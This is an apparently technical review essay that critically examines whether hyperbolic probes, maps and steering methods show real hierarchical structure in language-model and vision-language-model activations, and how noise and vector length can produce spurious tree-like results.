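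The accompanying blog post, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, reports a rank correlation of 0.967 for the hyperbolic probe at the last layer of both models. At that layer, the flat probe reached 0.955 on the chat model but only 0.488 on the reasoning model. In layers 8 to 21 of the reasoning model, the flat probe scored about 0.97, so a researcher using only flat probes would have found the same information, just not at the last layer.

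The extra room in hyperbolic space can't explain the gap, because a chain has no branches and fits exactly on a straight line. Raj makes the same point and concludes that the reasoning model's activations must favour hyperbolic decoding. But the gap may instead come from the activations' lengths. Between layers 25 and 27, the average length fell by 41 per cent while the variance of the lengths roughly tripled. A mapping that limits how far from the origin a long vector can land might protect a probe from such changes. It would be easy to check this by rescaling every activation to the same length and seeing whether the flat probe improves.

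The choice of tokens also made a large difference. In a separate test at the last layer, the hyperbolic probe scored 0.871 on words such as "wait" and "therefore", 0.468 on the final token and 0.390 on an average over all tokens. The post gives no scores for a flat probe on this test. Raj also ran the models with their weights compressed to 4 bits, and notes that this may have changed the activations.

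Yang and colleagues seem to offer some support for Raj's interpretation. Using their four-point score on ten open models, they found that last layers were closer to a tree than middle layers. But this was also true of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Raj's flat probe worked well on that model's last layer. Their paper defines the score as half the gap between the two largest sums, divided by the largest distance in the data, so by the triangle inequality it can't exceed 0.5. Yet the paper reports medians of about 0.995 in the middle layers of one model and several above 0.5 in last layers. The calculation must differ from the published formula, which makes the comparison between layers hard to interpret.

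### What radius means in HyperGuide

The encoder that Liu and colleagues trained on partial mathematical solutions also did better than a flat version, both at ordering new solutions by depth and at comparing their distances in the tree. Its training combines two losses. For two partial solutions to the same problem, where i is at a lower depth than j, the ranking loss is

max(0, rᵢ − rⱼ + γ),

where r is the radius. The loss is zero once the deeper solution lies at least γ = 0.1 farther out. The second loss takes three partial solutions, with i closer to j than to k in the tree, and is

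max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + γ′),

where d is hyperbolic distance and γ′ is another margin. It penalizes the encoder unless i is also closer to j in the ball.

An earlier version of *HyperGuide* used the same kind of ranking loss with different labels. In that version, the radius increased with the number of steps left to reach a solution, and dead ends were meant to lie near the rim. A small radius therefore meant "close to a solution" in the earlier version and "early in the solution" in the later one. Both versions used the Poincaré ball, and only the labels determined what the radius meant.

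The comparison with flat space is fairly well matched because both encoders use a two-layer network. The flat encoder is therefore already nonlinear, unlike the flat probe in the 2021 study of BERT. In the flat encoder, the average radius stopped growing at greater depths, although flat space allows points at any distance from the root. The curvature seems to have made the two losses easier to satisfy together. This is an advantage of the hyperbolic encoder, but it isn't evidence that the language model's own activations are hyperbolic.

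Curvature didn't help Zhang and colleagues read entropy, which is a single number rather than a tree. Their flat probe did slightly better on competition problems, and on GSM8K it ordered 88.0 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5 per cent for the hyperbolic probe. The flat probe also did slightly better when the researchers measured distance from the origin instead of closeness to an ideal point.

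### Displaying a tree

A clear display can make it hard to tell whether a hierarchy was in the activations or was built by an algorithm. *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) arranges the words of a sentence in a tree to explain the output of a text classifier based on BERT. Its method, Poincaré Explanation, uses two hyperbolic probes. One places words according to the classifier's labels, and the other learns depths and distances from parse trees with the same squared losses as the 2021 probe.

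The method combines the probes' output with a measure of how much the classifier's prediction changes when a word is missing. It then joins words and groups of words until a single binary tree remains. It would produce a tree for any input, even a random list of words, so getting a tree is not evidence about BERT. When Chen and colleagues removed each component in turn, the missing-word measure mattered more than either probe. They did not vary the curvature in that experiment.

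Even the flat plots in *H-Probes* call for some caution, since Dawes and colleagues chose most of their published examples for quality. Several examples show a model returning to a node it has already visited, with a line joining the two activations. These activations may well be close together simply because both belong to the same number in the answer.

### Guiding a model's next step

Liu and colleagues use their map to change what a language model does. At the end of each reasoning step, a small network takes the current point in the ball and predicts a direction towards a promising next step. A second network converts this direction into an extra token in the language model's input. The researchers also train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that the model learns to use the token.

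The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Version | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 77.5 ± 1.4 | 24.4 ± 0.7 |
| Flat | 74.4 ± 1.5 | 20.0 ± 1.8 |
| Hyperbolic, without the depth loss | 72.6 ± 1.2 | 21.6 ± 1.9 |
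| Hyperbolic, without the tree-distance loss | 74.2 ± 1.6 | 22.2 ± 1.4 |
| Adapter only, without the extra token | 70.4 ± 0.7 | 20.8 ± 0.8 |

The hyperbolic version solved about 15 more problems than the flat one on each benchmark. Both gaps are more than twice the larger standard deviation. There were only three runs, but this is the best evidence among these studies that curvature helps when intervening on a model.

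The flat token added 4.0 points in mathematics, compared with 7.1 for the hyperbolic token, but gave no benefit for programming. In a single run, Liu and colleagues also trained an adapter directly on the same ranking of next steps, without a map or an extra token. This adapter scored 74.8 per cent on MATH-500 and 22.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench, so a flat map seems to offer no advantage over this simpler method.

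Another experiment shows that the trained model uses the content of the token. In one run, accuracy on MATH-500 was 77.4 per cent with the correct token, 71.4 with a token from an unrelated problem and 70.2 with no token. Reversing the predicted direction lowered accuracy to 65.2 per cent.

These results concern a model that has learned to follow a hyperbolic signal. The encoder keeps learning while the adapter trains, so the final map is partly shaped to follow that signal. Its usefulness doesn't show that the original activations were arranged hyperbolically or that the original model used such an arrangement.

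### Steering at uncertain tokens

Zhang and colleagues leave the language model's weights unchanged and alter a few activations during generation. Their method, Hyperbolic Entropy Steering, acts when the entropy of the next token is above a threshold, which they set separately for each model. For the smallest of their three models, the threshold is 1, the entropy of a choice between about 2.7 equally likely tokens. In the main experiments, the method maps the activation into the ball and moves it a hyperbolic distance of 0.5 towards the ideal point that the probe associates with confidence. It then finds a change to the original activation that produces this move, and the model generates its next token from the altered activation. In a typical MATH-500 solution, the method intervenes at about 1 per cent of tokens.

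On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, they compared this with several other changes at the same uncertain tokens. The flat probe was trained the same way, and its step produced changes of the same typical size on the training data. A simpler alternative needs no probe. It subtracts the average activation at uncertain tokens from the average at confident ones and always moves in the resulting direction. In the table, "gained" counts wrong answers that became right, and "lost" counts right answers that became wrong.

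| Change at uncertain tokens | MATH-500, accuracy | Gained / lost | GSM8K, accuracy | Gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.20% | – | 84.84% | – |
| Hyperbolic probe | 76.00% | 16 / 7 | 85.37% | 23 / 16 |
| Flat probe | 73.40% | 10 / 14 | 84.69% | 15 / 17 |
| Constant flat direction | 76.00% | 13 / 4 | 84.91% | 20 / 19 |
| Hyperbolic probe, reversed | 74.60% | 9 / 7 | 84.99% | 16 / 14 |

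Zhang and colleagues note that the flat probe predicts entropy at least as well but without the gain in accuracy, and suggest that the gain depends on hyperbolic geometry. The difference in accuracy is probably not just chance. Across both benchmarks, the hyperbolic version alone was right on 48 problems and the flat version alone on 26. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4 per cent of the time.

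But this calculation treats the probes as fixed. The researchers trained only one probe of each kind for each dataset, so a second flat probe might do better or a second hyperbolic one worse. They also chose the hyperbolic step length after trying four values on the same test problems, but tried only one for the flat probe. On MATH-500, all four lengths improved accuracy, so the choice is less of a concern. On GSM8K, the four lengths changed accuracy by −0.30 to +0.53 points, a range that includes the flat probe's loss of 0.15.

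The constant direction's results are a bigger problem for the argument. On MATH-500, it and the hyperbolic probe each got 380 of 500 problems right. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, the constant direction gained one correct answer (0.08 points) and the hyperbolic probe gained seven (0.53 points). Over both benchmarks, the hyperbolic probe got 39 problems right that the constant direction got wrong, and the reverse happened on 33. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time.

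Zhang and colleagues attribute the hyperbolic probe's advantage over the flat probe to how directions vary in the ball. The direction towards an ideal point depends on the starting position, whereas the flat probe's readout has the same direction everywhere in its own space. But the constant direction also matched the best result on MATH-500, so a lack of variation is not sufficient to explain the flat probe's weaker results. Moving away from confidence also solved two more problems on each benchmark, so small improvements may need little more than a small push at the right time.

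The choice of which tokens to steer also mattered. When the researchers applied a hyperbolic step of the same size at every token, accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.0 per cent, slightly lower than with no steering.

Across three models and both benchmarks, hyperbolic steering gained 88 problems and lost 63. If steering made no difference on average, a split this uneven would occur about 5 per cent of the time. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of mathematical problems, steering with the same step length lowered the smallest model's score by eight problems out of 575. Hyperbolic steering was compared with the flat probe and with a constant direction at uncertain tokens only on that model, so the two larger models provide no further evidence about curvature.

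## How a tree can appear in data that has none

In several of these studies, hyperbolic methods did well on data with no branches, such as chains of deductions and levels of confidence. Random numbers are a harder test because they have no order at all. They can still look like a tree after a hyperbolic method processes them, and we can work out most of the reasons on paper.

### Equal distances and the star

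Suppose each point has d coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. The squared distance between two points is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean 2, so for large d it is nearly always close to 2d. The standard deviation of the distances is about 1/√(2d) of their mean, which is 2.2 per cent in the 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large and 1.1 per cent in 4,096 dimensions. Zubarev (2013), in *On stochastic generation of ultrametrics in high-dimensional Euclidean spaces*, proves that such distances, divided by √d, converge on a single value as d grows, even if the coordinates aren't normally distributed.

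Real activations have correlated coordinates, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. The effective number of dimensions is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the PCA eigenvalues of the activations. With 50 effective dimensions, the distances between points in Gaussian noise have a standard deviation of about 10 per cent of their mean.

If all points are the same distance apart, their distances fit a tree perfectly. That tree is a star, in which a central hub connects directly to every leaf, so any two leaves are two edges apart. A method that finds this tree is correct, but the star has no levels or groups below the hub, so it gives no information about which points are related.

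Hyperbolic MDS can draw a star much more accurately than flat MDS can. For two points at the same hyperbolic radius R, separated by an angle θ, the distance formula that Cvetkovski and Crovella use simplifies to

sinh(d/2) = sinh R · sin(θ/2).

When R is large, sinh x is close to eˣ/2, so

d ≈ 2R + 2 ln sin(θ/2).

The second term doesn't depend on R. It is 0 for opposite points, −0.69 for points 90° apart and −4.9 for points 10° apart. For many points spaced evenly around a circle, it averages −1.39 with a standard deviation of 1.81. We can therefore fit a table in which every distance is D by putting the points on a circle of radius D/2 + 0.69. The stress is then about 1.81/D, which is very small when D is large.

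In the flat plane, scaling the table of target distances doesn't lower the stress. *Inequalities and Positive-Definite Functions Arising from a Problem in Multidimensional Scaling* finds the flat arrangement with the largest average distance for a given spread around the centre. This arrangement also has the lowest stress when all the target distances are equal, and its formula gives a stress of √(1 − π²/12).

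| Layout of many equidistant points | Stress |
|---|---|
| Flat plane, best possible | 0.42 |
| Hyperbolic circle, D = 10 | 0.18 |
| Hyperbolic circle, D = 20 | 0.09 |
| Hyperbolic circle, D = 100 | 0.02 |

Noise therefore also gives lower stress in hyperbolic space, and the reduction can be as large as for a real tree. Moving from flat to hyperbolic space cut the stress to a quarter for the evolutionary tree of mosses, and cuts it to less than a quarter for equidistant points with D = 20. Distances in the moss tree cover a wide range, so equidistant points aren't a realistic null for that dataset, but they are a better null for high-dimensional vectors. Normally distributed noise in 4,096 dimensions has a D of about 90 without any rescaling. The five-dimensional hyperbolic map of gene measurements reached a stress of 0.046, and equidistant points with a D of about 39 would reach the same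 stress in two dimensions.

Noise also biases methods that choose the curvature with the lowest stress, as *Bayesian Hyperbolic Multidimensional Scaling* does. For equidistant points, the stress keeps falling as the curvature gets stronger, so the estimated curvature would strengthen until it reached the limit of the search or of the computer's precision.

The points form a ring at the rim and leave the centre empty. At D = 20, they have a Euclidean radius of 0.99995. A point in the middle would be only 10.7 from all the others instead of 20, so the algorithm pushes it outwards. The best flat layout, by contrast, is a filled disk that gets denser towards the edge, with 13 per cent of the points within half its radius. A viewer of the hyperbolic layout could easily mistake the empty centre for a missing ancestor and the ring for its descendants. If the distances are exactly equal, swapping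 any two points leaves the stress unchanged. In real noise, chance differences of about one per cent decide which points end up side by side, and a group of neighbours can look like a branch.

*Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* (Katsman and Gilbert, 2024) uses a star with three leaves to show why hyperbolic space suits trees. The star cannot be laid out in flat space without distorting its distances. The example is correct, but the leaves could equally be three unrelated points.

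Networks can cause a similar error. Wang and Smith (2025), in *Geometric Model Selection for Latent Space Network Models*, simulated networks by scattering nodes in a flat plane and linking nearby nodes more often than distant ones. They then applied flat and hyperbolic MDS to the shortest-path lengths and chose the geometry with the lower stress, a rule from earlier work. The rule labelled almost all of the flat networks hyperbolic, including every one with 100 nodes or more. Part of the reason may be that path lengths are whole numbers and often small, so many pairs of nodes are equally far apart. The rule also puts flat space at a disadvantage by fitting it with classical MDS, which doesn't minimise stress directly.

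### Random data that is nearly ultrametric

Another sign of hierarchy comes from triangles. A set of distances is ultrametric if

d(x, z) ≤ max( d(x, y), d(y, z) )

for any three points. Every triangle must then be either equilateral or isosceles with a short base. The leaves of a balanced tree have this property. In the eight-leaf tree, leaves 1, 2 and 5 have distances of 2, 6 and 6, because leaves 1 and 2 join each other before they join leaf 5.

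Murtagh (2018), in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, measured how often random data meet this condition. He sampled 300 triangles and checked whether the two largest angles in each were within 2 degrees of each other. The table gives the proportion of triangles that passed.

| Data | Dimensions | Isosceles, short base | Equilateral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
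| Normal noise | 200 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Normal noise | 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Normal noise | 20,000 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Two clusters | 20 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two clusters | 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Two clusters | 20,000 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.96 |

Uniform noise and random strings of zeros and ones gave almost the same results as normally distributed noise. Murtagh concludes that very high-dimensional data have a simple, hierarchical structure. This is true only in the sense that a star, the tree that equal distances produce, is a hierarchy, and he acknowledges that equal distances are a trivial case.

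The separate shares of equilateral and isosceles triangles are more useful than their total. Noise in 20,000 dimensions gives only equilateral triangles. With two equal clusters, about three quarters of all triangles have two corners in one cluster and the third in the other. These should be isosceles with a short base, which matches Murtagh's figure of 0.74. The totals alone, 0.98 and 0.96, would not distinguish the clusters from the noise.

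Encoding data differently can have the same effect as adding dimensions. Murtagh's *Hilbert Space Becomes Ultrametric in the High Dimensional Limit* (2018) uses a dataset of 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. With the original measurements, 1.7 per cent of triangles were ultrametric. Murtagh then replaced each measurement with a string of zeros and a single 1, whose position marked the value's rank among all values of that measurement. This gave 123 coordinates and raised the proportion to 94.8 per cent. Under the new encoding, any two flowers that differ on all four measurements are exactly √8 apart, no matter how large the differences are.

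### Scores for tree-likeness

Some researchers score the distances without drawing a map. The usual score starts from the four-point test that Yang and colleagues applied to language models. For each set of four points, the test takes half the gap between the two largest sums, and δ is the largest of these values. Sinha and colleagues and *Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering with Hyperbolic Representations* (2025) both divide 2δ by the largest distance in the data to get a relative score. They take a score near 0 to mean that the data resemble a tree.

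Points that are all the same distance apart also score 0, because all three sums are equal. For normal noise in 4,096 dimensions, the relative score should be about 0.06 over a million random sets of four points. In 768 dimensions it should be about 0.13. The audio network that Bhosale and colleagues described as naturally hierarchical scored 0.23 to 0.30 within a layer, which is farther from a tree than this noise. Its activations may still contain more hierarchy than noise does, because correlated coordinates reduce the effective number of dimensions, which raises the score. Without a score for noise with the same correlations, the network's score is very hard to interpret.

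Gilbert and Yim (2024), in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, warn about this mistake. They show that the average δ of normally distributed points goes to 0 as the dimension grows, although the points lie in flat space. They also show that another common test, which measures how far each side of a triangle lies from the other two, gives a different result. This distance is zero in a tree, but in a flat equilateral triangle the midpoint of a side is 43 per cent of a side's length from the nearest other side. Mathematicians have long known that the worst-case values of the two tests agree up to a constant factor, but Gilbert and Yim prove that the averages need not. In random networks where every node has the same number of links, the average δ hardly grows with the size of the network, while the triangles keep getting fatter.

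The triangle test doesn't solve the problem for activations, though. Even when points encode a tree perfectly as perpendicular steps, the straight lines between them in flat space form fat triangles, so the test would reject real hierarchies along with the noise.

*Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) measured δ for random points drawn from spaces of different curvature and dimension, including spheres, which curve in the opposite way to hyperbolic space. The measured δ fell as the number of dimensions rose. The paper suggests that higher dimensionality may make datasets more hyperbolic. But spheres can't be hyperbolic, so a likelier explanation is that the distances between points became more equal.

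Katsman and Gilbert also object that δ is 0 for every tree, however it branches. A ten-level taxonomy and a star therefore get the same perfect score.

### Long vectors look deep

The exponential map can also put noise at the rim. It places a vector of length L at hyperbolic radius 2L, so at c = 1 a vector of length 5 lands at a Euclidean radius of 0.9999. Vectors of standard normal noise in 4,096 dimensions have a length of 64, give or take 1.1 per cent. Their Euclidean radius is so close to 1 that double-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1, and the software has to move the points back inside the disk. If the researcher first rescales the vectors to an average length of 1, they form a thin shell at a radius of 0.76, and the centre is still empty.

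The mapping also changes the distances between vectors. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so before the mapping the direct distance between two of them is about 0.71 times the distance through the origin. After the mapping, this ratio is 0.997 at length 64. The distances are then almost exactly those of a star with the origin at its center, and this would happen with any long vectors that point in different directions.

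A tree-likeness score computed after the mapping is therefore almost meaningless. In a hyperbolic space of curvature −1, the gap between the two largest sums can't exceed 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, whatever the data. The largest distance in the mapped noise is over 250, so its relative score is below 0.006. Researchers who want to know whether activations resemble a tree need to measure the distances between them before the mapping.

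The exponential map turns differences in vector length into differences in depth. Many hyperbolic graph networks apply it to ordinary feature vectors at an arbitrary origin. Katsman and Gilbert call this step "not well-motivated", because the theorems about trees concern a good layout of a tree's nodes and don't imply that the features are arranged hierarchically.

A few coordinates can determine an activation's length. Suppose 1,024 coordinates each have a size of 0.1, which gives a length of 3.2. If one more coordinate has a size of 10, the length becomes 10.5 and the hyperbolic radius rises from 6.4 to 21. The token then appears more than three times as deep, even though the added coordinate may have nothing to do with the hierarchy.

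Position and word frequency could have similar effects. If activations grew longer towards the end of a sentence, a map would show word order as depth. The effect of frequency would be harder to detect, because general words are often more common than specific ones. If rare words had longer activations, "animal" would appear nearer the centre than "ocelot", and the map would look like a correct taxonomy while showing only how often each word occurs. A researcher can check for this by comparing general and specific words of similar frequency.

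The length of activations also changes from layer to layer. In the reasoning model that Raj studied, activations shrank sharply near the end of the model. A map with the same curvature for every layer would therefore show the tokens moving about two fifths of the way to the root, although their place in the chain of deductions had not changed.

Radius can still be a good measure of depth. *A Rotated Hyperbolic Wrapped Normal Distribution for Hierarchical Representation Learning* (2022) trained a hyperbolic variational autoencoder on a noisy artificial binary tree, and the picture preserved the hierarchy well. This could be checked by correlating radius with each node's known depth, but activations seldom come with depth labels.

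### Proofs about t-SNE

Methods that preserve neighbours can also create structure by magnifying small differences in distance, because they adjust to the local density. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE gives each point about 30 effective neighbours, even if those neighbours are only 3 per cent closer than the other points.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) prove theorems about this effect in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They measure clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and 0 when there is no separation.

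Their first theorem is that almost any clustered dataset has an "impostor" with exactly the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity, but whose silhouette score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. More precisely, the two datasets share every layout in which the forces on each point balance, which are the layouts where the algorithm can settle.

The construction adds a constant C to every squared distance. In t-SNE's formula for the neighbour probabilities, this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C/2σ²). The factor cancels, so the change doesn't affect t-SNE's output. Suppose the squared distances are 2 within clusters and 20 between them. Adding 100 makes them 102 and 120, so the ordinary distances go from 1.41 and 4.47 to 10.1 and 11.0, and the silhouette score falls from 0.68 to 0.08.

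Bergam and colleagues prove that any map t-SNE can produce from a dataset can also come from the same number of almost equidistant points, with all squared distances within a tiny margin of 1. In a demonstration with 200 points, they changed the squared distances by about 1 per cent and got strikingly different maps. They chose these changes to produce particular pictures. Points in high-dimensional noise are also almost equidistant, but the theorem doesn't imply that noise will usually produce a convincing tree.

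The impostor also keeps more of the original's structure than you would expect from its silhouette score. Adding a constant to every distance doesn't change which of two distances is larger, so the impostor preserves any hierarchy that was present in their order. When Bergam and colleagues tested this on 2,638 blood cells, the impostor's clusters were much less distinct than the original's, but its tree of clusters had the same structure. For this dataset, t-SNE exaggerates the strength of a real pattern.

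A single extra point can hide real clusters. Adding one point at the overall mean of 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions made the two groups disappear from the map. The mean is closer to most points than they are to each other, so it becomes their nearest neighbour and takes up much of their neighbour probability. A researcher who adds the average activation to mark the root of a tree would be adding this kind of point.

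Bergam and colleagues found the same weakness with vectors that the language model RoBERTa produced for 2,225 BBC news articles. Adding 220 points of this kind halved the map's silhouette score for the articles' topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not cause a comparable drop.

The reason is that t-SNE hides outliers. However far away a point is, its neighbour probabilities must add up to 1, so other points always pull it in. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 on a t-SNE map of a large dataset, whatever it was in the data. In practice, it was seldom above 0.2. Among 5,050 users of a financial service, PCA kept most of the 50 fraudulent users apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

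### Do the proofs apply to hyperbolic maps?

Bergam and colleagues don't discuss hyperbolic space, but some of their results apply directly to it. The usual hyperbolic t-SNE uses the same neighbour probabilities as the flat version, so adding a constant to the squared input distances doesn't change its objective either. A dataset and its impostor therefore have the same hyperbolic maps, so if hyperbolic t-SNE can draw a deep tree, it can draw the same tree from points that are almost equidistant.

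The proof of the limit on outliers relies on distances and forces in the flat map, so it doesn't carry over directly to the disk. A similar limit may hold there, but nobody seems to have proved one. Flat t-SNE has also been proved to separate clusters that are far enough apart in the data, and this too would need a new proof for hyperbolic space.

Other hyperbolic methods differ in how they treat the added constant:

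- UMAP subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, so by its formula the neighbour graph stays the same if we add a constant to the plain distances. Adding one to the squared distances does change the graph, which fits Bergam and colleagues' finding that flat UMAP gave similar but not identical maps of the blood cells and their impostor. Hyperbolic UMAP builds the same graph.
- Poincaré maps use one width σ for all points and don't rescale the link weights. A constant added to the squared distances makes every link weaker, which changes the similarities, so the first theorem doesn't apply.
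- CO-SNE starts from hyperbolic distances and adds a loss for the radius. Even if the neighbour probabilities stayed the same, the impostor's points would need to fit into hyperbolic space at suitable radii, and it is unclear whether they could.

A hierarchical method can process noise without producing a clear tree. *Tree-SNE* (2020) describes a method that combines t-SNE with hierarchical clustering, and includes a test on 5,000 random points from a flat plane within a 100-dimensional space. Ordinary t-SNE made the points look clumped, but the tree-SNE plot had fairly even branches with no clear hierarchy. The points varied in only two dimensions, so the test doesn't cover high-dimensional noise, where distances are nearly equal. Running a method on null data is still useful because it helps researchers recognise what noise looks like in that method's plots.

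### Labels can supply the tree

A flexible probe can learn a tree from its labels, and testing it on new examples doesn't always reveal this. Suppose a network assigns each of 100 image classes its own random vector in 1,024 dimensions, and each image lands close to the vector for its class. As with the eight leaves, one matrix can map these vectors onto an invented tree. New images of the same classes will also land in the right places, so the probe will score well on them even though the network stores no relation between the classes.

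Holding out whole classes is a stricter test. The probe has no training data on where a held-out class belongs in the invented tree, so its predictions for that class should be no better than chance. If the activations contain a hierarchy, the probe should place a held-out kind of bird near the other birds.

### Real hierarchies give the same signs

None of these signs shows that a hierarchy is absent. Zubarev describes creating a real one by scattering several new points around each of a few random points, scattering more around those, and keeping only the last generation. In many dimensions, the distance between two of the final points depends only on how recently their lines of descent separated. With two branches at each of three levels and the same variance at every step, the squared distances are in the ratio 2 : 4 : 6, as between the leaves of the eight-leaf tree.

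Such data also produce low hyperbolic stress, ultrametric triangles and a δ close to 0. They can also produce the ring, because an accurate map containing only leaves should have an empty centre.

Data with a real tree can also have nearly equal distances, as noise does. In the tree with ten levels and 1,024 leaves, half of all pairs of leaves are on opposite sides of the top split, and another quarter separate one level below. If the activations are sums of perpendicular steps, the distances between leaves vary by only about 9 per cent.

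A histogram of the distances can sometimes distinguish noise from Zubarev's branching data, because noise has one peak and the branching data have one for each level. In the ten-level tree, the two largest distances differ by about 5 per cent. If we build this tree by Zubarev's method in 4,096 independent dimensions, the distances vary randomly by 1.1 per cent, and the two peaks remain distinct. With 50 effective dimensions, the distances vary by 10 per cent, and the peaks merge.

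## Controls and audits that test whether the curvature matters

A hyperbolic method can find a real hierarchy even if its curvature contributes nothing. Kim and colleagues ran the fullest test of this, auditing seven released vision-language models from three families (MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP). Like CLIP, these models learn to place an image near its caption in a shared space, but their space is hyperbolic instead of flat. Their designers wanted general concepts to lie near the centre and specific ones farther out.

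### The dimensionless radius

The audit's main measurement is

u = √c · ρ,

where −c is the curvature and ρ is the length of a point's ordinary coordinates in the Lorentz model. At a given u, hyperbolic space stretches local distances by a factor of u / arsinh(u) compared with flat space. The stretch is 2 per cent at u = 0.37, 10 per cent at 0.84 and 13.5 per cent at 1. For a point that lies a fraction s of the way from the centre of the Poincaré disk to the rim, u = 2s/(1 − s²), so the 10 per cent mark is a little over a third of the way out.

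Among 500 test images, the largest u in any of the seven models was 0.37, or 18 per cent of the way to the rim, and each model's median was between 0.20 and 0.28. In two of the models, Kim and colleagues compared the hyperbolic distances between points with the Euclidean distances between their coordinates. For 95 per cent of pairs, the two agreed to within 0.26 per cent. Although these models use hyperbolic space, a flat space would give almost the same distances.

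In the Poincaré probe for BERT, by contrast, curvature has a large effect on distances, though that effect may not be what improves the scores. The probe's loss requires a u of about 1.2, 3.6 and 10 for words at depths 1, 4 and 9, respectively.

The software for the vision-language models stops c from falling below 0.1, so Kim and colleagues retrained all three families with a lower limit of 0.001. In the base-size HyCoCLIP, c fell to about 0.009, but ρ rose from 0.64 to 2.02 and u barely changed, from 0.202 to 0.195. Performance changed little, and the model became slightly better at matching images with captions.

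Part of the explanation is the entailment loss, which uses cones like those behind the ring-shaped maps of Bhosale and colleagues and of Li and colleagues. In these models, a cone's half-angle is arcsin(0.2/u), which reaches its maximum of 90° at u = 0.2. Lowering the curvature widens the cones, so the model can reduce the penalty without learning which concept is more general. A low rate of violations is therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy. But the entailment loss isn't the only cause. When Kim and colleagues removed it, the curvature still fell to its limit, about 2,700 training steps later than with the loss.

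### Angle, length and shuffled pairs

Points in a nearly flat space can still form a hierarchy, so Kim and colleagues also tested for one directly. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, they compared distances in WordNet with the angles between the models' vectors for the class names. The correlation was 0.49 for the base-size MERU, 0.47 for HyCoCLIP and 0.46 for PHyCLIP, compared with 0.37 for CLIP. These higher correlations don't show that hyperbolic space helped, because they use only angles. Adding the difference in length between two vectors explained at most 0.13 percentage points more of the variance in the released models. Retraining HyCoCLIP with the lower limit on c raised its correlation from 0.46 to 0.51, even though its curvature fell by a factor of ten.

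This test can't rule out radial depth, because all 100 classes are leaves. In a perfect hyperbolic map of the eight-leaf tree, every leaf has the same radius, so differences in length would add nothing there either. The result shows only that the correlation isn't evidence of radial depth.

The next test compared each class with its coarse class, such as "maple" with "trees". If length encodes depth, the more specific name should have the longer vector. Kim and colleagues counted how often this was true, then repeated the count after randomly re-pairing classes with coarse classes.

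| Model | Child longer than parent | Average after shuffling | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERU, base, released | 61% | 61.0% | 0.0 |
| HyCoCLIP, base, released | 35% | 37.1% | −2.1 |
| PHyCLIP, base, released | 42% | 44.2% | −2.2 |
| PHyCLIP, large, released | 18% | 22.9% | −4.9 |
| MERU, base, retrained, run 1 | 82% | 78.1% | +3.9 |
| MERU, base, retrained, run 2 | 84% | 77.1% | +6.9 |
| MERU, base, retrained, run 3 | 85% | 83.1% | +1.9 |

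A score of 85 per cent is little evidence of a learned hierarchy when random pairs score 83 per cent. Only the second of the three runs passed the detection threshold, so a researcher who had just that run might have reported a discovery.

The shuffle control can also miss real effects. When Kim and colleagues planted artificial effects of various sizes, the test detected them 80 per cent of the time only once the gap reached about 13.5 points. The largest gap in a released model was about 5 points, in the wrong direction, but the test could easily miss a real effect of that size. The control also cancels any difference between whole levels. If every parent had length 1 and every child length 2, real and shuffled pairs would both score 100 per cent. The released models clearly don't separate levels this completely, since their raw scores are between 18 and 63 per cent. The retrained MERU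 models could still have a general difference between levels, although the wording of the prompts could also cause one.

Kim and colleagues did find some radial signals. Captions of whole images tended to have longer vectors than captions of a region in the same image, and did so more often than when the captions were re-paired. But length again added almost no information beyond the angles.

HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP were also better than CLIP at retrieving images for broad categories. At base model size, their average precision was about 0.33, against 0.19 for CLIP. MERU, which is also hyperbolic, was no better than CLIP. The advantage correlates with training on captions of image regions, which MERU lacks, rather than with hyperbolic geometry.

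Kim and colleagues state that their results don't rule out hierarchy in these models or show that hyperbolic space is the wrong tool. Other training methods or data might make real use of the curvature. The audit concerns networks trained in hyperbolic space, so it doesn't settle what a hyperbolic map of an ordinary network's activations would show.

### Flat baselines on perfect trees

Katsman and Gilbert found a more basic problem in research on graph neural networks, which make predictions about a graph's nodes by passing information along its links. Researchers had reported large gains for many hyperbolic versions over flat networks on tree-like graphs. Several of these comparisons used a 2019 program in which two lines of code squeezed the simplest flat network's features into a ball of radius 1.

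Removing those lines raised the flat network's score for predicting links on Disease, a dataset whose graph is a perfect tree. The score rose from 72.6 to 98.7, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while the best hyperbolic network scored 98.4. The flat network used only a list of features for each node, not the graph, so the task didn't require representing the tree. Hyperbolic networks still did better at classifying the nodes of Disease, where the flat network improved from 28.8 to 80.3 but a hyperbolic network called HyboNet scored 96.0.

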